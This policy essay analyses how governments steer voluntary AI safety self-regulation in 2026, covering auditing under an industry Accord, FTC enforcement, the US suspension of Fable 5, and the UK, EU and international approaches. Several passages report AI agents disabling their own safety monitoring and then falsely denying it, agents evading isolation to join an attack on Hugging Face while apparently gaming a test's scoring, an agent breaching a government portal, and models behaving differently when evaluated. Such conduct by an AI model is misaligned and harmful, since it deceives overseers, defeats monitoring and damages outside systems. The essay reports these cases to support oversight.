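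James Ellis, who used to run the institute, explains in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015) why other industries have found the institute's model hard to copy. He points to a single accident that changed the whole industry, regional utilities that hardly competed, nearly identical technology and no trade secrets to protect. An engineer from one utility could therefore walk through another's control room without learning anything of commercial value, which would not be true of a Google engineer visiting OpenAI.

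Self-policing has done much worse without a regulator's involvement. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest American investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after Bear Stearns and others had misjudged the risk of mortgage-backed securities. The National Commission concludes that self-policing can add to government oversight but can't replace it.

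| | Responsible Care before 2002 | The nuclear institute | The Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Each company | Peers and permanent inspectors | An internal team and an auditor that the company hires |
| Who sees the results | The industry association | All the chief executives, the insurer and, for serious problems, the regulator | The company's own board committee |
| What a bad result costs | Nothing in practice | Embarrassment, higher premiums, possibly closure | An instruction to fix the problem |
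| Regulator behind it | Ordinary pollution law | One that can shut a plant | None with a duty to enforce it |

### Who would audit the AI companies

Under the Accord, each company chooses and pays its own auditor. The four layers don't specify what the auditor may see, so access will depend on the contract. One auditor might read internal messages and question engineers, while another might see only a written description of the controls.

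The company that writes this contract also decides whether to renew it. An auditor who reports a serious fault might lose a client worth millions of dollars and would have only the Accord's six signatories from which to replace it. The nuclear inspectors face less of this problem because their institute covers every utility and no plant can switch to a more lenient inspector.

Avani Desai, who runs the auditing firm Schellman, argued in Fortune that the Accord has a giant loophole because its signatories never defined who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through audits of very different rigour. Nothing in the Accord prevents a firm from helping to design a company's controls, agreeing to examine only some of them, and then writing a favourable report,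 which a customer might read as approval of the whole system.

Schellman sells AI audits, so Desai would profit from rules that required accredited auditors. But anyone can confirm the missing definitions by reading the Accord, and the conflict of interest she points out would exist regardless of her own interests. Her remedies are more open to suspicion because established firms already have most of what she wants to require: minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, published methods and independent review of the auditors' work. She also says audits must stay affordable for smaller developers.

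The auditors would need to know how models behave and how attackers might misuse them, as technical evaluators do, and how to test controls and weigh evidence, as accountants and security auditors do. The AICPA, an American accountants' body, and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, have begun to offer both kinds of expertise together, with new technical tests every quarter. The planned industry body, SAFA, would also accredit auditors, but it has not started work.

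Auditing a firm's controls avoids one problem with testing its models. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, so even full access to a model may not show how it would act in use. An auditor can check whether alarms work without relying on the model to behave normally, but the model may interfere with the alarms. On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. The company said it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An audit that found the monitoring working a week earlier would not have prevented this.

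Embedded evaluators, which Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September, would partly solve this. Unlike an auditor, who leaves after an examination, an embedded evaluator would stay and could see a problem as it developed. The nearest equivalent is a nuclear regulator's inspector who works full-time at a plant, but a plant can't send the inspector away, while a company that admits an evaluator voluntarily can withdraw access. Unless the company's promise includes a right to warn the government or the public, the evaluator can only report to the people who run the company.

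Rost borrows a test from the political scientist Mark Bovens that is useful for all these arrangements. A company is accountable if outsiders can observe its conduct, a competent body can make it justify that conduct, and that body can impose consequences. US Food and Drug Administration regulation of AI in medical devices meets all three conditions. The agency reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, holds public advisory meetings, and can order a recall or withdraw approval. Under the Accord, the auditor observes the company's conduct, but only the company's own directors can demand an explanation or impose a consequence. Rost describes the voluntary commitments of AI companies as the weakest institutional design of the six arrangements in the paper, but only one rater made that judgment.

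### What the incidents of 2026 showed about outside checks

The attack on Hugging Face in July led to the fullest outside check so far. METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved and published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that agents OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another had been communicating, and that hundreds of them had joined the attack. They appeared to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

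A company's own announcement might leave out this kind of information, so the investigation supports the case for outside evaluators. But METR investigated only after the attack had harmed another company, which had its own reasons to complain. A fault that affected only OpenAI's internal systems might never have prompted an inquiry. METR also can't fine a company or order it to change anything, so its report provided observation, in Rost's terms, but no consequences.

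In other cases the public depended on OpenAI to report its own failures. By 16 October the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). It deserves credit for publishing them, since a company that hid its failures would look safer. But OpenAI chose when to disclose them. One of its agents breached the Australian Medicare portal in June, but the Australian government learned of it only in September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

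Three months is a long time to leave a system's owner uninformed, whatever the damage, because the owner won't know to look for further intrusions or fix the weakness. The voluntary commitments set no deadline for telling a victim. New York's 72-hour rule won't provide one, because developers will report to New York, not to a foreign government.

Outside checks also depend on staff who are willing to talk to the checkers. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI says an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company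 of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and answered that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

No outsider has published enough evidence to settle who is right. A company needs some rules on what its staff may share, even with an evaluator, because evaluators see secrets that rivals and thieves would want. But if the company alone writes those rules and decides who has broken them, other employees may become cautious, whoever is right in this case. The Accord's internal teams will have the same weakness, since their members work for the company they are checking.

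### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

American law provides one sanction for breaking a voluntary promise. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. Under the Commission's 1983 policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who are acting reasonably and concerns something that matters to their choices. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone. So although no federal law requires an AI developer to hire an auditor, a developer that advertises audits but never commissions any may be breaking the law.

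Vague promises are hard to enforce this way. A company that said it would "aim" to hold a board meeting by January has hardly deceived anyone if the meeting takes place in March. A company can also withdraw a promise before breaking it, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its commitment to pause. The Commission would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, which is easier for a claim about data privacy than for one about testing models for biological weapons risks. And it must find out that a company broke its promise, so someone still has to monitor compliance.

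The penalty for a first offence is usually light. Most cases end in a settlement in which the company agrees to an order, typically lasting 20 years, that forbids further deception and often requires outside assessments. The Commission can generally seek fines only if the company violates that order, at more than $50,000 per violation. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ended the Commission's main way of recovering customers' money in court.

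In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises. The final settlement order of 2012 included no fine, but it required Facebook to hire an independent assessor to examine its privacy controls every two years. The assessor, the accounting firm PwC, reported that the controls were working effectively between early 2015 and early 2017. In that same period Facebook learned that an outside researcher had passed its users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order, about 9% of its previous year's revenue.

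The fine was large enough to worry any AI developer, but it came seven years after the settlement, and the assessor had given no warning. AI companies will also choose and pay the auditors who judge their controls, but no binding order will back those audits.

After the Accord's signing, the Commission announced an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. It could cover their plans for joint restraint as well as their promises, because the Commission enforces both competition and consumer protection law. The investigation lets the Commission demand documents and testimony, which gives it far better access than the public has. But the Commission can't order the companies to adopt safeguards they never promised unless their conduct was itself illegal.

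A state can also sue a company over harm, whether or not the company broke a promise. California did so on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of OpenAI's inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026).

The Commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force. Stan lists him among the officials at the meeting where the companies agreed to the Accord's deadlines, so he knows what they promised. But if a company missed a deadline, he would have to decide whether to prosecute it over an arrangement that his own administration negotiated and praised.

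## What metagovernance requires of governments

Metagovernance, the steering of self-regulation from outside, requires a government to be close enough to companies to influence what they agree to, and independent enough to act against them when they fall short. These requirements can conflict, as in Ferguson's double role, because a regulator who helps negotiate a promise may hesitate to enforce it.

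### Four tools and how they fail

*Metagoverning Collaborative Innovation in Governance Networks* (Sørensen and Torfing, 2017) divides the means of steering a network into framing, design, management and participation. Governments can do the first two from a distance, but the last two require officials to work directly with the network's members. If the government steers too tightly, members lose their reason to take part, and if it steers too loosely, the network's aims drift away from public goals. The last two columns of the table show how these risks apply to each tool.

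| Tool | What the government does | If it steers too little | If it steers too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Sets the task and its limits, explains why the task matters, attaches money or privileges | Companies define the task to suit themselves | Officials fix the answer in advance, so the parties have nothing to negotiate |
| Design | Creates the forum, chooses who joins, sets the rules for deciding | Familiar and powerful firms fill the seats | The rules shut out people whose cooperation the scheme needs |
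| Managing | Makes it cheap to meet, settles conflicts, helps participants learn from one another | Disputes harden and talks stall | Officials press for consensus and bury real disagreements |
| Taking part | Joins the talks and tries to bring the parties' goals together | Officials learn too late what the companies have agreed | Officials become one more interested party and can no longer referee |

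The tools depend on one another. In 2023 the White House chose the topics and the companies but assigned no official to manage the arrangement afterwards, and companies later interpreted the same promise differently.

Whom a government should invite to take part depends on whether it mainly wants results or democratic legitimacy. For results, Sørensen and Torfing advise inviting people with resources and knowledge. The government should leave out anyone who could block agreement, unless the others can contain them and taking part would give them a stake in the outcome. For legitimacy, it should invite everyone the decision affects and give the weaker groups the knowledge and rights they need to be heard.

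The Accord follows the advice for getting results. Its signatories include Meta and Nvidia, which could have obstructed it from outside and whose chief executives had publicly opposed a wider AI regulator, but no one signed on behalf of the public.

### A Belgian plan that took 13 years to fail

*How to Metagovern Collaborative Networks for the Promotion of Policy Innovations* (Stevens and Verhoest, 2016) examines how the Belgian federal transport department tried to steer with very little authority. From 1997 the department wanted federal and regional bodies to agree on a national plan for sustainable transport. But the regions controlled roads and inland waterways, the department had kept few powers besides some railway matters, and regional law ranked equal to federal law.

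The department intervened too little at first and too much later. It consulted the regions only after the federal bodies had agreed among themselves, and it did nothing about the resulting resentment because it assumed that everyone saw the need for a plan. After it missed its first deadline, it gave the regions a bigger role and started with rail, the topic they cared about most. When the talks stalled again in 2002, it drafted a plan itself, using measures that seemed to have general support. The regions saw this as an abuse of its position, and the talks turned to what the department was allowed to do.

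In 2004 the parties agreed that the department could break a deadlock only with a solution that fitted everyone's policy aims, respected the division of powers, improved on existing policy and served the common goal. Almost any serious measure would fail this test. A tax on road haulage, for example, would have hurt the Flemish ports and became taboo. The regions turned to their own plans in 2005, and the department ended the process in 2010.

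Stevens and Verhoest conclude that a metagovernor in this position should stay within its mandate, build trust before pressing for results, and not fall back on planning alone. They acknowledge that studying one failed case, without a successful one for comparison, may exaggerate the effect of each mistake. In another study they discuss, a metagovernor revived the talks by telling participants how they ought to think. Stevens and Verhoest doubt that the Belgian regions would have tolerated such preaching from a department with so little power over them. Whether a tool works can therefore depend on the authority of the metagovernor using it.

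### Five capacities

Sørensen and Torfing, borrowing a list of resources from the political scientist Christopher Hood, say that a successful metagovernor has authority, money, a central position with many contacts, and an organisation able to support the network. Private bodies may have some of these, but governments usually have them all. The cases and tools discussed so far point to five capacities that partly overlap with Hood's list.

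Governments also need technical knowledge, which Hood does not list separately. In many fields a ministry can hire the experts it needs, but in AI the companies employ most of them. A government that can't test a model can't set a sensible threshold for danger or tell a serious warning from an exaggerated one.

Metagovernance requires money and staff. Framing may take only a speech and a page of text, but managing a network and taking part in it are permanent jobs.

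**Authority to step in.** Metagovernance often relies on formal authority. *From government to governance…to meta-governance*, a systematic review of 79 empirical studies, found that the metagovernor used such authority, for example a mandate for the network, in 41 of them.

**Agreement among public bodies.** In 25 of the studies in *From government to governance…to meta-governance*, several metagovernors at different levels steered the same network, and these bodies may have different aims. Private metagovernors have the same problem. In one case, several organisations tried to coordinate competing sustainability standards, but their interests diverged and they recreated the confusion they were trying to remove.

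**Legitimacy with outsiders.** Daugbjerg and Fawcett (2017), in *Metagovernance, Network Structure, and Legitimacy*, classify networks by the relations between state and society inside them and by how far they integrate different interests. The four resulting types differ in input legitimacy (whether the people affected had a say) and output legitimacy (whether the results are good). A small group of experts and companies might write an excellent safety standard that the public has no reason to regard as its own.

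Government steering does not guarantee legitimacy either. In 11 of the 79 studies, the metagovernor pursued its own policy goals instead of acting as a neutral broker, and one study of Denmark concluded that the way local politicians steered had weakened local democracy.

The review is a limited guide to governing AI. Of the 79 studies, 24 include a British case, and much of the rest comes from the Nordic countries. The networks were often local and dealt with matters such as town planning. Few of these networks dealt with companies that operate worldwide and know far more than the officials.

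### The framework of June 2026

The American government has more of these capacities than any other, and in 2026 it tried to use them. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May but rejected the draft a few hours beforehand. He reportedly did so after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

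Trump signed a reduced version on 2 June. This text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a voluntary framework that works as follows:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic intelligence, uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
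2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts.
3. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose partners who will get the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order states that it gives no authority for a mandatory licence. It also leaves out most of the dangers that the companies had promised to watch for. The threshold depends only on a model's cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not meet it.

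The agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August, and the White House declined to publish it. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't know which models it covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations, ranging from the small-government group Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to release it. They accepted that he might withhold some details for national security, but argued that a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. The administration was still refusing in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

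De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments may reasonably review such models before release. She asks whether the review is a governance process, with published thresholds and time limits, or a way for officials to keep their discretion. She points to older export controls, under which the government kept its assessment methods secret but published the encryption key length that brought a product under the rules, so companies could work out their obligations for themselves.

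The order lets an AI developer ask where it stands. But outsiders cannot check whether developers with similar models get the same answer, which matters most for companies in dispute with the administration.

### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week after Trump signed the order. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners that defend computer systems.

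On 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic received a government letter that used export controls to bar every foreign national, including the company's foreign employees, from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

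The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including some much weaker ones and some from rivals, and all eight completed it.

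This account comes from an interested party, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders argued in an open letter that the capability was not new, and the government disclosed no specific threat. The government's side comes mainly from an anonymous senior official, who told Politico that the White House had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate before it turned to export controls.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though the filter also refuses more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations.

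Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, prompt notice of serious ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that the two sides negotiated in private, so the next company in this position will have no guidance on what the government expects.

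Here the government had the authority to step in, and it got results within hours. The agreement that followed also gave it more access than the order of 2 June could require. But it used export controls, which were made for other purposes. They normally apply to defined end uses, such as developing a weapon, whereas the export control order withdrew a commercial service from a whole class of people regardless of how they used it.

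### Is it a licensing system?

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to limit the release. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also written by Conner for the Center for American Progress, argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does, because the government now decides when a model may go on sale and who gets it first.

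The Center usually opposes this administration but concedes that the action against Anthropic's Mythos model may have been legitimate. It worries mainly about secrecy, which would let a president approve one company's model and hold back a rival's without giving a reason. Critics with different politics reached the same verdict. On the day of OpenAI's limited release, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the programme a de facto involuntary licensing regime.

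A licence in the strict sense is a permission that the law requires, and no law required OpenAI to wait. The evidence for a general system is also limited to two companies in one month. The Fable 5 order came after the model's release, in response to a particular flaw, whereas a licensing authority decides before release. Still, OpenAI asked, waited about two weeks and launched when the government agreed. It had just watched a rival lose its main product in an evening, so the difference between a request and a requirement was small.

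The government issued an order under the export-control statute, and Anthropic complied, so the order took effect without a judge having to approve it. The legal site Just Security underestimated the government's options when it argued that the courts would quickly stop any mandatory permit system because the June order invokes no statute that could support one.

Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the outcome a "shadow AI policy" of interventions without clear rules. In the table's terms, the administration steered too much in individual cases and too little in general. It could switch off one company's model in an evening but gave the other developers no published standard to meet. Three months later, the Accord gave them four layers of control but made no official responsible for checking those controls. Crowell & Moring saw the Accord as a move in the opposite direction from the June order.

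### Which agency steers

Several agencies deal with the same few developers, and their powers and aims differ.

| Body | Its role | What it did in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Sets the classified threshold | Took the lead in deciding which models count |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, in the Commerce Department | Enforces export controls | Ordered the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in the Commerce Department | Tests models under voluntary agreements and can't restrict them | Tested Fable 5's safeguards |
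| Pentagon | Buys and uses AI | Designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates the rest | Agreed on the Accord's deadlines with the companies |

The Pentagon treated Anthropic as a danger to its supply chain while the Commerce Department kept a testing agreement with the same company. Within the Commerce Department, one bureau shut Fable 5 down because someone had got past the safeguards. The department's testing centre then examined both the old safeguards and the new ones and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards may still have a gap, so both can be true, but the government would have done better to consult its experts before issuing the order.

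CAISI has shown that it can measure AI models' capabilities, so it has the technical knowledge that metagovernance needs. In May it judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the best models, and in July it found another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, comparable to an American one from about six months earlier, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. But the Atlantic Council describes CAISI as underfunded and without a confirmed director. The June order gave the central decision to the NSA and required only consultation with CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

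The Atlantic Council's analysis proposes that Congress write a division of labour into law. CAISI would review models, and the export-control bureau could restrict one only after a written finding from CAISI. For an emergency order, the government would have to send its evidence to congressional committees within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. Under these rules, the bureau would have had to persuade CAISI before withdrawing Fable 5, and CAISI later praised the model's safeguards.

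Joining testing and enforcement so closely can discourage developers from reporting flaws in their own models, as the analysis acknowledges. Suppose a shutdown would cost a developer 100, and it has found a flaw in its model. If it tells the testing centre, it thinks the chance of a shutdown is 0.3, so it expects to lose 30. If it says nothing, there is a 0.2 chance that someone else reports the flaw and a shutdown certainly follows, so it expects to lose 20. A company that cares only about money would therefore keep quiet. If the law gave companies that report their own flaws time to fix them, and this cut the chance of a shutdown to 0.05, the company would expect to lose only 5 and would report. The Atlantic Council proposes that the threshold for a review should not depend on what companies volunteer. A protected period for repairs would address the same problem by making it less risky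 for companies to report.

The Super Intelligence Force is responsible for coordinating these agencies. Its leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026).

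That gives it authority and excellent contacts. But none of its four leaders runs the Commerce Department, which oversees the testing centre and the export controls, or the Treasury, which helped to write the June framework. The force can settle a dispute between agencies only if the president backs it, and its first report is not due until about the start of February 2027.

### Jessop's objection

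Jessop expects metagovernance to fail, as markets, states and networks do, because no one is in a position to guarantee success. He also thinks that politicians keep the right to open and close arrangements for partisan advantage, and can seldom resist intervening when it is at stake. Better coordination might therefore not help much, since a government could have all five capacities and still use them badly.

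Jessop warned that governments which abolish a way of steering for ideological reasons may have to reinvent it, citing the Bush administration's reversals after 11 September 2001. The American record on AI supports this warning. Seventeen months after the Trump administration cancelled the duty to share safety test results, models had become good at hacking and the administration was building a new way to see them before release. The government would have found it easier to arrange the testing it needed in 2026 if the earlier reporting had continued.

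Jessop still advises governments to steer. He recommends that they decide in advance what outcome would be good enough, keep several ways of steering available so they can switch when one stops working, and proceed as if success were possible while expecting to fall short. He calls this last attitude "requisite irony".

A varied repertoire of governance methods is more valuable when the methods fail independently. If an outside auditor and a government tester each miss 30% of dangerous faults, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 9%. If both rely on the same information from the company, they will tend to miss the same faults and could together miss close to 30%. A government therefore gains more from a second check that has its own access to the models than from one that reads the auditor's report.

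Every governance arrangement falls short of some goal, so the claim that all governance fails, taken literally, can't help anyone choose one. It is more useful to compare how badly they fail. The nuclear institute missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse, and Responsible Care had no measurable benefit for pollution before 2002, but these failures were not equally serious.

### Britain's testing by consent

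Britain relies much more on persuasion. Its AI Security Institute, a government research body, grew out of a taskforce that ministers set up in 2023 with £100 million, roughly what the American nuclear institute spent in a year. The money paid for specialists who can test advanced models themselves.

Developers give the British institute access voluntarily, and no law obliges them to wait for its results or act on them. According to Anthropic's June statement, the institute, the American government, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. If the institute found a serious danger and the developer disagreed, the institute could inform ministers or publish its findings, but it couldn't delay the release.

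Relying on consent gives companies less reason to hide things, since an honest answer can't lead directly to a penalty. But the institute sees only what companies choose to show, and a developer with something to hide can decline. In the nuclear industry, private inspection worked alongside a regulator that could close a plant, but Britain has no regulator with equivalent power over AI models.

The institute also depends on the US government. The June export-control order covered all foreign nationals, which on its face includes British government evaluators. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, notes that the American framework lets the US government preview covered models before any other trusted partner. The British institute may therefore need permission from both the developer and the US government to test an American model, and British ministers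 control neither decision.

### Europe's code with a law behind it

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it covers duties that the AI Act makes mandatory. The Act requires developers to document their general-purpose models and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from companies, researchers and civil society, and the European Commission published it in July 2025.

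A company has the same duties under the Act whether or not it signs the code, but a signatory can use the code to show that it complies, while other companies must show this by other means. In the formula for voluntary agreements, a firm promises something to avoid a law that might pass. Here the probability of a law is already 1, and a firm signs to make compliance cheaper and more predictable. A company that stays out of the code still bears the cost of complying, so it has much less to gain by free riding.

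Most of the large American developers signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and so did Mistral AI from France. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Its refusal is a useful test of the design because it later signed the Accord, which asks companies to promise something similar without any law behind it.

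Signing has not made every company open with the public. By June 2026, Mistral still had not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul. The code's safety chapter mainly requires companies to give their frameworks to the Commission's AI Office, so a company can satisfy the regulator without showing the public much.

The Act delayed enforcement by a year. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models, and order them to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. These powers are four months old,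 too new to judge by results.

On paper, the EU comes closest to having both a network and the authority to correct it. Companies took part in drafting the code, and a public body can act if they ignore their duties. Its weak point is technical knowledge, since the Commission must judge models that companies mostly build outside Europe. A large fine would also need strong evidence, and developers have the best access to it.

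### Steering among governments

The discussion so far has covered a single government, or a union of governments, steering companies. The Bletchley Declaration and the UN-week call raise a harder question because governments themselves make the promises.

One possible model is a network of networks. *From government to governance…to meta-governance* describes cases in which a public body steers many separate networks together, as when the Danish government reformed housing policy to encourage cooperation between each municipality and its local housing associations. For AI, each government would steer its own developers, and a central body would keep the national arrangements compatible.

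The Danish government could do this because it had authority over the municipalities and could change the rules they worked under. No body has that authority over the United States and China. The research offers little guidance on how to manage without one, since only 3 of the 79 studies in the review had a public metagovernor at the international level. The review's discussion of "orchestration" fits this situation better. An orchestrator has no legal control, but influences others indirectly by giving intermediary organisations ideas, money and support.

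Public testing institutes are the most obvious intermediaries. At the Seoul summit, governments agreed to cooperate on research, testing and guidance. In November 2024, ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Commission, Japan and Kenya, launched a network of institutes. The institutes can compare methods without first agreeing on who may build what. A shared test for dangerous cyber capabilities would let governments see whether their thresholds match.

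Two things now make a common standard harder to write. The American threshold is classified and belongs to an intelligence agency, so other members can't compare their own with it. The institutes also don't all have the same job, and one that studies only hacking would have trouble agreeing on a standard with one that also studies loss of control over AI. According to LawAI, the scope of Germany's new institute is still unsettled. The decision to create it seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity, but its initial core is to cover both security and safety, with one agency responsible for each.

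The United States has by far the most authority over the leading developers, but other countries have little reason to accept it as the metagovernor. At the G7 summit in June, French President Emmanuel Macron warned over lunch with Trump and AI executives about a country that "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". The National Law Review reports his remark and adds that the United States cannot switch off Chinese models that anyone can download. By mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the text that passed through OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to different models. Each time Washington uses its power over American models, it gives foreign customers more reason to choose models it does not control.

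Nearly every state belongs to the United Nations, which gives it contacts and a claim to speak for people AI affects. But it has no testing laboratory comparable to the national institutes and no power over developers. The leaders behind the UN-week call asked member states only to explore a new institution, and they launched the call without the United States or China.

Like the Belgian transport department, any such institution would have to deal with members whose law ranks equal to its own. The Belgian case suggests that it should involve the most powerful members from the start, begin with a subject they want to discuss, and not write the agreement for them. Incident reports are a plausible first subject. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents, and a government can report an accident without giving up any control over its companies.
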